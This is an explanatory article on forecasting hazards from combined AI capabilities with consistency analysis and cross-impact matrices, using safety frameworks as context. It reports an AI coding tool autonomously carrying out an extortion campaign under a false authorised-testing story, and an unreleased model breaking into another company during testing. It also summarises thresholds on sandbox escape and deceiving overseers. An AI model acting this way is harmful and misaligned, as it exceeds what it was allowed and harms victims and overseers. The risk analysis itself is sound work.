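# Forecasting hazards from combined AI capabilities: cross-impact matrices and consistency analysis

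## How separate AI capabilities can combine into a hazard

Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) may require a system with several abilities. For example, a system that can find flaws in software, work for days without supervision and write persuasive messages could be dangerous in a way that a system with only one of those abilities is not. But AI developers test mostly for one ability at a time. Cross-impact matrices and consistency analysis are methods for forecasting combinations of developments. Experts judge how the developments in each pair affect or exclude one another, and a calculation shows which combinations follow from their judgments. Both methods come from general futures research and are decades older than present AI systems.

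### A criminal operation that joined three capabilities

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used an AI system's cyber skill, autonomy and persuasive writing in a single campaign that year. The criminal used Claude Code, a tool built on Anthropic's Claude models that carries out programming work from instructions in ordinary language, to break into organisations, copy their confidential data and demand money for keeping it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic also mentions occasional demands above $500,000.

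The operator used Claude Code's cyber skill to break into networks. Claude Code searched for vulnerable systems, helped to collect passwords and other credentials, and reworked malicious software when defences recognised it. It carried out these steps autonomously, where earlier systems would have advised a person on how to do them. The operator had written standing instructions, including a false story that the work was authorised security testing, but within those instructions Claude Code made many of the decisions, such as how to enter a network and which data to take. It also used the stolen data to persuade victims to pay. It read their financial records to work out how much to ask for, then wrote each victim a separate note that cited its finances, its number of employees and the regulations it might have broken.

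Anthropic concluded that a single operator with such help can have the effect of a whole criminal team. It had good evidence of what the software did, because it was investigating accounts on its own service. But it had no comparison case, so nobody knows what the same person would have achieved with an AI system that had only two of the three capabilities. Criminal groups practised data extortion before AI systems could help them, and in this case too a human supplied the aim and the cover story. The case therefore shows that the three capabilities worked together, but not how much of the harm came from their combination. Even stating that question requires some definitions.

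### Capabilities, evaluations and combination hazards

A capability is something an AI system can do at a stated level. The definition includes the level because "can write computer code" covers both solving a school exercise and writing software to attack a bank. A single-capability evaluation measures one capability and compares the result with a limit set for it. A combination hazard is a possible source of harm that is absent or small when each capability occurs alone but large when they occur together.

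*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2023) was an early statement of the problem. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, persuasion and manipulation, long-horizon planning and self-proliferation, and observes that the riskiest scenarios would generally involve several of them together. It therefore proposes that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities, taken together, would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused the model or that it pursued harmful aims of its own. A model that lacks one of the required capabilities may still be able to get it by recruiting people or using another AI system, which complicates any forecast.

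In one kind of combination, the hazard arises only when every capability is present. A burglar who needs both a key and an alarm code gains nothing from either alone, so withholding one prevents the burglary unless the burglar can buy it from someone else. Tests of single capabilities are least reliable for this kind of combination, because each capability may look harmless until the last one is available.

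In other cases one capability amplifies another. A patient human attacker can use an AI's cyber skill to damage one target at a time. Autonomy adds little harm of its own, but it lets the same attacker work on many targets at once. An evaluation of cyber skill alone will then detect the danger but underestimate its size.

One capability may also make it possible to use another. In a case separate from the extortion, Anthropic's report describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, to fund the country's weapons programmes. Anthropic judged that they could not communicate professionally or do basic technical tasks without it. Fluent communication helps a person get hired, and programming skill earns a salary only after that, so the order matters here, unlike with the burglar's key and code.

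Real cases mix these patterns. In the extortion campaign, the break-in provided the records needed to tailor the ransom notes, and autonomy amplified both the break-in and the tailoring.

### Measuring an interaction

A simple calculation separates what capabilities do together from what they do singly. Write R(A) for the risk of some specified harm, over some specified period, when AI systems have capability A but not B. Write R(B) for the reverse case, R(AB) for the risk when they have both, and R(none) for the risk when they have neither. If the two capabilities merely added their separate contributions, the risk with both would be R(none), plus the amount that A adds, R(A) − R(none), plus the amount that B adds, R(B) − R(none). Subtract that total from the actual risk with both, and the remainder is the two-way interaction:

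R(AB) − R(A) − R(B) + R(none)

Epidemiologists call the same quantity the "interaction contrast" and use it to study whether two exposures, such as smoking and asbestos, do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. The following example uses invented figures.

| Relation between A and B | R(none) | R(A) | R(B) | R(AB) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects that add up | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 0 |
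| B amplifies A | 1% | 3% | 1% | 12% | 9 points |
| Both are necessary | 1% | 1% | 1% | 20% | 19 points |
| Either one is enough | 1% | 10% | 10% | 10% | −9 points |

The value in the last row is negative because the capabilities are substitutes. An attacker who can talk an employee into revealing a password has less need for the skill of breaking in without one.

With three capabilities, the calculation starts from the risk with all of them and takes away the baseline, the amount that each capability adds alone, and the three two-way interactions. Most of the terms cancel, and the three-way interaction is:

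R(ABC) − R(AB) − R(AC) − R(BC) + R(A) + R(B) + R(C) − R(none)

Suppose that A is autonomy, B is cyber skill and C is persuasion, and that the harm is a severe attack within a given year. The risk is 1% with none, any one or any two of these capabilities, and 20% with all three. Each two-way interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The three-way interaction is 20 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 19 percentage points, which is all of the added risk. A developer who tested the capabilities only individually and in pairs would find no added risk.

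The size of the interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. If the risk is 1% with neither capability, 2% with A, 3% with B and 6% with both, the formula gives an interaction of 2 percentage points. On a multiplicative scale there is no interaction, because A doubles the risk with or without B. Percentage points are better for counting expected harm because they translate directly into additional attacks or victims. The example with autonomy, cyber skill and persuasion contains an interaction on either scale, because the risk stays flat until the third capability appears.

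Estimating the values is much harder than doing the arithmetic. An evaluation measures how well a system performs tasks, while R also depends on who has access to the system, which safeguards surround it and how well the potential victims defend themselves. Testers also can't easily remove one capability from a general-purpose model without affecting the others. They can limit its tools or working time to roughly approximate "cyber skill without autonomy", but a model that writes good code and understands people brings both abilities to every task. Most values of R for future systems will therefore be based on judgment.

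### What the safety frameworks say about combinations

Leading developers publish frameworks that specify which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and described their capability thresholds as points at which "specific AI capabilities would pose severe risk". Several of the frameworks have changed since then, but they still divide the danger into domains, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and set thresholds within each. The current versions also cover combinations of capabilities, but unevenly.

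OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, which requires safeguards before the company deploys a model, and a Critical threshold, which requires them even during development. According to the cybersecurity entry, models able to get past OpenAI's monitoring or break out of a sandbox (a closed environment for running software safely) could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate all other risks.

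OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed" (deceiving people into giving up access or information). This definition combines the same three capabilities as the extortion campaign. But long-range autonomy is only a "Research Category", an area that OpenAI studies but has not set a threshold for. OpenAI's listed response also depends on a second capability. If a model has reached High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment, in which a model causes harm of its own accord.

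Other entries are defined more narrowly. Autonomous replication and adaptation, another Research Category, covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". A model that spread by hacking would thus fall under the cybersecurity category. This avoids counting one danger twice, but it leaves dangers that combine capabilities to whichever threshold happens to cover them.

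OpenAI's framework does not cover persuasion. OpenAI reserves it for severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and holds that persuasion risks do not meet its criteria. It handles those risks through usage rules and investigations of misuse. That is defensible for persuasion alone. But the criteria require a path to severe harm within the capability area being assessed, so a capability that matters mainly in combination with others can fail to qualify. OpenAI partly allows for this problem, because its Research Categories can include capabilities that cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other risks.

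OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after an unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds. Its *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity because, given suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without a human directing each step. The last condition requires some autonomy, so a threshold named for one domain can cover a combination of capabilities if it describes a complete task rather than a single skill.

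Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for novel ones. The others cover AI systems that automate research in important fields and misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. The policy has no threshold for cyber skill or persuasion. It addresses catastrophic risks, and the 2025 extortion campaign against 17 organisations was far below that level. Anthropic dealt with that campaign through its ordinary enforcement, banning the accounts and starting work on a detector for similar activity.

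The threshold for misaligned systems combines capabilities with conditions of use. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for both autonomous, goal-directed operation and "subterfuge", so that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Reliance and access depend on how people use a system, so tests of the model alone cannot reveal them, and Anthropic accordingly heads the column "Capability or usage threshold". The entry on automated research describes how one capability could lead to others. Anthropic writes that automating AI research alone could speed up progress until "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly". It also warns that by then AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments while having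 strong capabilities for deception, which would make the evidence of safety suspect.

An earlier change to Anthropic's policy also suggests this. Until October 2024, a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own was a trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic then decided that this ability, at the levels it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards, and made it a signal for further tests instead. The current policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses both the individual threats and the overall risk. An analyst could cover combinations of capabilities in that report, but the policy does not prescribe a method for finding them.

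Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, points at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm if its developer took no further precautions. In version 2.0 (February 2025), the company explained that staff set these levels by tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow each one. A level can therefore contain several capabilities, provided that somebody has foreseen the path. Version 3.1 added another kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in certain domains. According to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it also merged the misalignment and machine-learning research domains, which Anthropic's policy keeps apart but connects. Google DeepMind (2025) described its wider risk assessments as "holistic",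 with systematic identification of risks and comprehensive analysis of a model's capabilities. Such an assessment could reveal combinations, though much would depend on the staff who carry it out, and the newsletter analysis criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also organises risks by domain. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, specifies four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers normally set tiers for each risk, defined by model capabilities. The Code lists autonomy, long-horizon planning and tool use separately, as possible sources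 of risk, so one capability can count towards several of the four risks. Under the Code, developers also decide whether the overall risk is acceptable, as well as each individual risk. OpenAI has adapted its own rules to these requirements and to a Californian law in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, but states that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

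Developers have written several combinations of capabilities into their thresholds, and a threshold that describes a complete attack covers whatever skills the attack requires. But the combinations in these documents are the ones developers happened to think of, mostly within a single domain or between a dangerous skill and autonomy. OpenAI gives only half a sentence to persuasion combined with cyber skill.

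### What forecasting could add

Cross-impact and consistency methods are meant to search combinations of capabilities before any AI system has them. An analyst lists the relevant factors, which may include safeguards and access as well as capabilities, asks experts how each pair is related, and computes which combinations are possible, likely or stable. Asking about pairs is attractive partly because there are far fewer of them. Ten capabilities, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, far more than any panel could discuss one by one, but only 45 pairs. The search can also reach further ahead than whole-task tests, in which an existing AI system must carry out a complete harmful task in a safe setting. However, its results depend on the list of factors and on the experts' answers. In the example with a 1% and a 20% risk, correct answers about the risk from every pair would not have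 revealed the danger from all three together.

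## Consistency analysis: listing every combination and removing the impossible ones

In consistency analysis, an analyst lists the factors that matter (descriptors), gives each a few possible values (states), and forms every combination of one state per descriptor (configurations). Experts then judge which pairs of states cannot occur together, and the analyst removes every configuration that contains such a pair.

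### From Zwicky's box to pair ratings

The practice of listing every combination comes from Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss-American astrophysicist who promoted it as "morphological analysis" from the 1930s until his death in 1974. In his *Halley lecture*, Zwicky explained its appeal in wartime, when "not even the richest nation" could afford to try every line of technical development, and described its use on jet engines. *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis* (Ritchey, 1998) adapts a small example from him. Energy can be kinetic, electrical, chemical, thermal or nuclear, and an engineer can choose one of these five forms for the source, one for transmission and one for storage, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 configurations. Kinetic–electrical–chemical could be a hydroelectric plant that charges a battery, and chemical–thermal–kinetic could be a combustion engine that drives a flywheel. Most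 of the others are less familiar, and an engineer who works through the full list has to consider them too.

Zwicky expected the analyst to examine every configuration, but there are soon too many to examine. When the Swedish Defence Research Establishment, where Tom Ritchey worked, analysed the future of Sweden's bomb shelters after the Cold War, ten descriptors produced more than 100,000 configurations. Russell Rhyne in California and Ute von Reibnitz at the Battelle research institute had already found a remedy independently and published it in the 1980s. If two states contradict each other, every configuration that contains both is impossible, so experts only need to judge pairs of states. Ritchey named this step cross-consistency assessment.

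Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, explains how to count configurations and pair ratings. Multiplying the numbers of states of all the descriptors gives the number of configurations. Multiplying the numbers of states for each pair of descriptors and adding the results gives the number of ratings. Nine descriptors with four states each make 262,144 configurations but need only 576 ratings. A rating records whether two states can coexist and has no causal direction, so each pair of states needs one rating, whereas a cross-impact matrix needs two.

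A facilitator first asks the group whether two descriptors constrain each other directly. If they do, the group marks each pair of states, one from each descriptor, as a good fit, possible but doubtful, or impossible, and records its reasons because outsiders will ask for them. The first attempt often shows that people had been using the same word for different things, which is why Ritchey calls the procedure a "garbage detector".

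According to Ritchey, between 1% and 10% of the configurations remain in most of these models. Many more usually remain in models of the distant future, because nobody can confidently rule much out. The same is probably true of forecasts of AI capabilities, even those that look only a few years ahead.

### A grid with 108 configurations

The following grid covers the three capabilities from the extortion campaign, plus two conditions of use.

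| Descriptor | States |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Low: a person directs each step. Medium: works alone for hours. High: works alone for days and buys the online services it needs. |
| Cyber skill | Low: explains known flaws. Medium: exploits known flaws. High: finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended systems. |
| Persuasion | Low: writes generic messages. Medium: tailors messages to the reader. High: keeps up a deception through weeks of conversation. |
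| Access to money and tools | Narrow: can only exchange text with its user. Wide: has a budget and free use of the internet. |
| Safeguards | Weak or strong. |

There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 configurations. The three pairs of capabilities need 9 ratings each, or 27 in all. Rating the three capabilities against access takes 3 × 6 = 18 ratings, and rating them against safeguards takes another 18. Rating access against safeguards takes 4, for a total of 67.

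Suppose that a panel strikes out three of these 67 pairs. The judgments here are invented.

| Pair struck out | The panel's reason | Configurations containing it | Newly removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High autonomy, narrow access | A system that can only exchange text cannot buy services | 18 | 18 | 90 |
| High cyber skill, low autonomy | Finding unknown flaws takes more steps than a person could direct | 12 | 12 | 78 |
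| High cyber skill, weak safeguards | No developer should release such a model | 18 | 9 | 69 |

The last pair removes only 9 new configurations because the earlier deletions had already removed the other 9 that contain it.

Ritchey warns beginners against striking out pairs that conflict only indirectly, and recommends asking about each pair of descriptors whether the relationship is really direct. For example, a panel member might strike out high cyber skill with narrow access because skilled hacking takes long independent work, which in turn takes tools. That argument depends on autonomy, which the grid already covers. Striking out the pair as well would remove three more configurations, all with medium autonomy, for which the argument fails.

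### Which contradictions justify a deletion

The panel made each of its three deletions for a different kind of reason. Ritchey distinguishes logical, empirical and normative constraints, and the distinction matters more in a search for hazards than in most planning.

Logical contradictions follow from the meaning of the terms. In the Swedish shelter study, building shelters only in the largest cities contradicted a policy of giving everyone the same quality of shelter. High autonomy with narrow access is also a logical contradiction, because in the grid, high autonomy includes buying services. The analyst can safely delete such a pair as long as the definitions stay the same. If high autonomy is redefined as only working for days, the pair becomes possible and the analyst has to restore the configurations that contain it.

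An empirical constraint rests on what people know about the world. Ritchey's example is that nobody can prevent an earthquake, to which he adds "yet". Constraints that may not last are a serious problem for technology forecasts, because the technology they assume will change. Deleting the pair of high cyber skill and low autonomy, for example, depends on a guess about how future AI systems will find flaws. Ritchey lets groups put a special mark on pairs that a new technology might make possible. In a hazard search, marking a pair this way is usually better than deleting it, since only something as firm as a law of nature justifies deletion.

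Normative constraints concern what people ought to do. Swedish fire chiefs told Ritchey's group that they could supply specialised equipment to nearly every rescue service, but that doing so without proper training was bad policy. A planner choosing among policies can reasonably delete the combination of widespread equipment and inadequate training, but someone looking for hazards should keep it, because irresponsible choices are one way that hazards arise. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) advises using normative constraints with care and labelling them clearly.

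A normative deletion can remove the worst case from the grid. Suppose that extortion on the scale of the 2025 campaign requires at least medium levels of autonomy, cyber skill and persuasion, together with wide access and weak safeguards. Eight of the 108 configurations meet those conditions. If the panel deletes every configuration with high cyber skill and weak safeguards because nobody should allow that pairing, it removes four of the eight, including the worst case, in which all three capabilities are high. If the panel makes only the logical deletion, 90 configurations remain, including all eight.

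### Uneven capability profiles

Empirical judgments about AI can also be wrong because raters rely on their experience of which human skills go together, and AI systems do not have to follow the same pattern. For example, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 could not explain the rules to a child, as a human player at that level could.

General-purpose models are much broader than a chess computer, but their abilities can also be uneven. In spring 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model found suppliers for unusual orders and refused requests for dangerous goods, but employees talked it into discount codes and free goods, and the shop lost money. In the same year a criminal used Claude to write ransom notes tailored to each victim. A rater who assumed that a skilled persuader must be hard to persuade would have ruled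 out a combination of abilities that seems to have existed. The two cases may have involved different versions of Claude. The evidence is also thin because it comes from one shop and a model that newer ones have long since replaced, but one real case is enough to refute a judgment that something is impossible.

The panel's second deletion could fail in the same way. A model might find an unknown flaw in code that a person puts in front of it, yet lose track of any task that lasts for days. A patient attacker could supply the persistence that the model lacks. The 12 configurations with high cyber skill and low autonomy would then include real hazards. Ritchey wants groups to stay open to combinations that at first look impossible "or just plain weird". As a safeguard, the panel could require raters to justify every empirical deletion by explaining what mechanism would stop any AI system from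 having both states. It would not accept "no current model does" as an explanation.

A model's abilities can also be uneven within a single descriptor. "Cyber skill" covers finding flaws, writing software to exploit them and moving through a network undetected, and a model may be good at only some of these. Raters who must assign such a model one state will probably go by its average ability, although a particular attack may depend only on its best skill.

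### Graded ratings and the German consistency matrix

Panels that are reluctant to declare a pair impossible can grade it instead. Von Reibnitz used a scale from −2 to +2, and the German engineer Jürgen Gausemeier used one from 1 to 5. On both scales, the lowest grade means total inconsistency, the middle one means no relationship, and the highest means that the two states strongly support each other. The analyst adds up the grades of all the pairs in each configuration, ranks the configurations by their totals, and groups similar ones into a few scenarios. The analyst normally drops any configuration with a totally inconsistent pair, however high its total.

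In *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022) grade how well each pair of states fits together, from −3 to +3, and score a combination by its average grade. In one example, an electricity company faces new competitors from other industries while few customers switch supplier and digital technology changes slowly. New competitors fit badly with each of the other two states (−3 and −3), but those two fit well with each other (+3), so the average is −1. Good pairs can therefore compensate for a bad one. Seeve and Vilkkumaa point out that letting one bad pair exclude a whole combination can discard interesting combinations because of a single judgment.

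Averaging the pair scores would keep some of the uneven profiles in the list. Every configuration in the five-descriptor grid contains ten pairs. If high cyber skill with low autonomy scores −2 and each of the other nine pairs scores +1, the configuration averages 0.7 and stays in the list with a fairly high rank.

A ranking still favours configurations whose elements fit together well, but a hazard may consist of elements that fit together badly, such as a very capable model with careless safeguards. The grades are also imprecise. Gräßler, Scholle and Thiele (2020) note in *Improving Scenario-Technique by a Semi-Automatized Consistency Assessment Based on Pattern Recognition* that users can hardly tell a 4 from a 5, so small differences in rank mean little.

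In the last step, the analyst reduces the consistent configurations to a few scenarios and discards most of them. Grienitz and Schmidt's *Development and Assessment of Future Scenarios* gives an example from the car industry in which more than 5 million of about 19 million configurations were consistent. The software reported 100 of them, which the analysts then grouped into five scenarios. Grouping can also put configurations with different outcomes into the same scenario. In one of the five, logistics became more important in 65% of the configurations, while its costs rose sharply in the other 35%.

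Seeve and Vilkkumaa select the smallest set of configurations that includes every state at least once. A company that wants to test its strategy against a few contrasting futures loses little by this, but a search for hazards can lose the combinations it is meant to find. In the AI grid, the selected set could consist of three configurations, with all three capabilities low, all medium or all high. It would then leave out every configuration in which the capabilities are at different levels. When searching for hazards, it is better to keep the full list of surviving configurations and use the grades only as notes on how doubtful each one is.

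### Choosing the descriptors

If the analyst leaves a capability off the list, no later step can recover it. Without persuasion, for example, the grid shrinks to 36 configurations and 37 ratings. Even perfect ratings then can't distinguish an AI system that can tailor a ransom note to a victim's finances from one that can't.

The usual way of choosing descriptors can leave out a capability that a hazard depends on. Grienitz and Schmidt describe projects that begin with 40 to 80 factors and keep 15 to 20. Participants rate each factor's influence on every other factor, from 0 to 3, and its importance to the question. Factors that strongly influence the others and score high on importance usually stay. Broll, Blumberg and Weber (2020), in *Constructing Consistent Energy Scenarios using Cross Impact Matrices*, likewise look for factors that influence others more than others influence them, partly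 to limit the experts' workload. This makes sense in planning an electricity grid, where a few outside forces drive the rest. But an AI capability can supply the missing part of a hazard without driving any other development. Persuasion does little to make a model more autonomous or better at hacking, so it could easily score low on influence and be dropped. The importance rating might keep it in, but only if the participants already suspect that persuasion matters.

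An analyst can instead work backwards from harms, asking what each would require. The nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed, the developers' thresholds and reports of real incidents are natural starting points. This ties the descriptors to danger but limits them to harms that somebody has already imagined, which is also the weakness of the developers' thresholds. Adding a few capabilities that nobody has yet connected with a particular harm would help.

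Adding descriptors takes little extra rating work. A sixth descriptor with three states, such as the ability to deceive overseers, would raise the number of ratings from 67 to 106. The number of configurations would triple to 324, but a computer can check them.

### How many states, and what besides capabilities

Grienitz and Schmidt recommend four or five states per descriptor. Ritchey suggests starting with the finer division when a group disagrees. The group can then merge two neighbouring states if they receive the same ratings against everything else, and should split a state that turns out to cover important differences.

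Ritchey's merging rule needs a correction before anyone uses it to look for hazards. None of the three pairs that the panel struck out involves persuasion, so if the panel rated every pair only as possible or impossible, low, medium and high persuasion would have identical ratings. The panel could then merge them into one state, and the grid would no longer include differences in persuasion, even though it matters a great deal whether a victim believes the message. Two states should merge only if they have the same ratings and make no difference to the danger.

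Dividing a capability into more states is useful only if people can tell the states apart. Five states for each of the three capabilities would produce 500 configurations and require 139 ratings, but raters who cannot say how the fourth level of persuasion differs from the fifth would give noisy ratings. Defining each state by a task that a system either can or cannot complete makes the boundaries easier to check and lets evaluators place an existing model in the grid.

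Access, safeguards and users are not properties of the model, so it is less obvious that they belong in the grid. Ritchey sees no formal obstacle to mixing different kinds of factor, and the shelter study combined technical, financial, political and ethical ones. Access belongs because it has a direct logical link to autonomy. Safeguards and users belong because they change how much harm a given set of capabilities can do, although they rarely make a capability impossible. Once the panel withdraws its normative deletion, safeguards no longer exclude anything in this grid. An analyst who needs to save effort could assume weak safeguards and a skilled, malicious user throughout, which leaves 54 configurations. The analyst would still find the worst cases but could not tell which of them strong safeguards would prevent.

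### From possible configurations to dangerous ones

A consistent configuration is one that could exist. Seeve and Vilkkumaa stress that it need not be probable. It need not be harmful either. For example, a model with low capabilities, narrow access and strong safeguards is consistent but irrelevant to a hazard forecast. Experts therefore have to rate the danger of the remaining configurations in a separate step. They should rate each configuration as a whole, because adding up the danger of its pairs would miss a harm that appears only when three capabilities occur together.

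Writing a rule, like the conditions for extortion above, and having a computer apply it takes minutes, but this finds only the kind of harm the rule's author had in mind. A panel that reads all 90 remaining combinations and asks what somebody could do with each is more likely to find something new.

The panel can read all 90 configurations, but a large grid would leave too many. With nine descriptors of four states each, about 2,600 configurations would remain even if the pair ratings ruled out 99% of them. The ratings make it easy to discard impossible configurations, but the number left to judge as wholes still grows with every descriptor. The panel could limit the work by starting from the profile of an existing model and rating only the configurations that differ from it by one step in one or two descriptors. Any it rates as dangerous would be good candidates for a whole-task test, since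 the next model might reach them.

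## Cross-impact matrices: how one event changes the probability of another

A cross-impact matrix records how each event, if it occurs, changes the probability of every other event. An analyst can use it to estimate how often any combination of events would occur, whereas consistency analysis only lists the combinations that could exist.

### From a card game to a computer program

The forecasters Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised the method in 1966 for Future, a game that the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away as a promotion. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes how the game worked. Each card named a future event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how the event changed the chances of others. Players could also invest in an event to make it more likely. Sometimes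 the best investment was an event two or three steps before the outcome they wanted.

Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, turned the game into a computer program in 1968. Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, reviewed this program and its successors. When one event occurred, the program changed the probability P of another to P ± s × P × (1 − P), where s ran from 0 to 1 and grew with the strength of the link and the time left for it to act. If an event did not occur, the program left the other probabilities unchanged. Selwyn Enzer, another early developer of the method, objected that the formula allows only small changes to the probabilities of very likely or very unlikely events. Even a probability of 20% can never rise above 36% in one step. That would be a serious fault in a forecast of AI capabilities, where one advance might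 make another nearly certain. Enzer replaced the formula with odds ratios, which Gordon also uses in the 1994 version.

### The algorithm

1. List events that will either occur or not occur by a given date. Most studies use between 10 and 40.
2. Estimate the initial probability of each event.
3. For each ordered pair, ask what the probability of the second event becomes if the first one occurs.
4. Convert all the probabilities to odds, which are the probability divided by one minus the probability. Divide the new odds by the initial odds to get an odds ratio for each ordered pair. Calculate another ratio for the case in which the first event does not occur.
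5. Choose an event at random and draw a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the event's current probability, the event occurs. Multiply the odds of the events still undecided by the matching ratios.
6. Repeat step 5 until every event is decided. This completes one play.
7. Run many plays and count how often each event occurs.

In Gordon's sample matrix, for instance, event 1 has an initial probability of 0.25, or odds of 0.33. If event 2 occurs, event 1 rises to a probability of 0.60, or odds of 1.5, so the odds ratio is 4.5.

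The meaning of the final counts depends on how the experts made their estimates in step 2. If they judged each event in isolation, the counts are new estimates that include the influence of the other events. If they had already allowed for the other events, which Gordon says is more common, the counts should stay close to the initial probabilities. In that case, the matrix is useful mainly for tests. To test sensitivity, the analyst changes one doubtful judgment and runs the plays again to see whether the results change. To test a policy, the analyst changes the probabilities it would directly affect or adds the policy as a new event.

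### Limits on a conditional probability

When experts have allowed for the other events, their initial probabilities restrict the answers they can give in step 3. Event A can occur either with B or without it, so:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + (1 − P(B)) × P(A given not B)

The analyst knows P(A) and P(B), but P(A given not B) could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 gives the largest possible value of P(A given B), and setting it to 1 gives the smallest:

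(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(B) ≤ P(A given B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

A lower limit below 0 becomes 0, and an upper limit above 1 becomes 1. In Gordon's example, event A has a probability of 0.5 and event B has a probability of 0.6, so P(A given B) must lie between about 0.17 and 0.83. Out of 100 possible futures, A occurs in 50 and B in 60, so both must occur in at least 10. The lower limit is therefore 10/60, or about 0.17. An expert who estimates P(A given B) as zero has to change that estimate or one of the initial probabilities. Gordon says one of the main benefits of the exercise is what participants learn from making such corrections.

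### A run with three AI capabilities

The matrix below covers three possible events, one each for autonomy, cyber skill and persuasion. In each event, an AI model that anybody can download and run reaches the high level of that capability in the previous section's grid within a year. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| If this event occurs | Initial probability | Autonomy becomes | Cyber skill becomes | Persuasion becomes |
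|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.50 | – | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Cyber skill | 0.40 | 0.75 | – | 0.125 |
| Persuasion | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | – |

All six conditional probabilities are within the limits, but the limits exclude very little when an event is rare. Persuasion has a probability of only 0.10, so the probability of autonomy given persuasion could be anything from 0 to 1.

Suppose the program chooses cyber skill first and draws 0.31. Cyber skill occurs because the draw is below its probability of 0.40. The odds of autonomy then triple from 1 to 3, which raises its probability to 0.75, and the probability of persuasion rises to 0.125. The program next chooses persuasion and draws 0.62, so persuasion does not occur, and the probability of autonomy falls to 0.74. The final draw is 0.55, so autonomy occurs. The play ends with autonomy and cyber skill but no persuasion.

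Over a very long series of plays, the eight possible outcomes occur with these frequencies:

| Outcome | Share of plays |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 37.2% |
| Autonomy and cyber skill | 25.8% |
| Autonomy only | 18.0% |
| Cyber skill only | 9.0% |
| All three | 4.2% |
| Persuasion only | 2.8% |
| Autonomy and persuasion | 2.0% |
| Cyber skill and persuasion | 1.0% |

The individual events occur in 50%, 40% and 10% of plays, as they should. If the events were independent, all three would occur together in 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2% of plays, so the links between them roughly double that chance.

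A sensitivity test shows that the algorithm can understate the effect of one event on another. If the analyst sets autonomy to 100% and runs the plays again, cyber skill rises to only 50%, although the panel judged that it would rise to 60%. The shortfall occurs because the program decides events in random order. In half of the plays it decides cyber skill before autonomy, so autonomy cannot affect the result.

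Gordon's tests show the same pattern. In an example about the chemical industry, experts judge that more government intervention would raise the probability of declining returns on research from 0.20 to 0.40. When Gordon makes the intervention certain, the program's estimate rises only to 0.29. An analyst can avoid the problem by always deciding the assumed event first. In the AI example, this raises the probability of cyber skill to 60% and that of all three capabilities together to 8.6%, compared with 6.7% in the random-order test. Gordon and Hayward's 1968 program did something similar for events that had to come before others.

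### A matrix that passes the limits and still contradicts itself

Each limit applies to a single conditional probability, but a pair of events has two, and these must be consistent with each other because P(A) × P(B given A) and P(B) × P(A given B) both equal the probability that both events occur.

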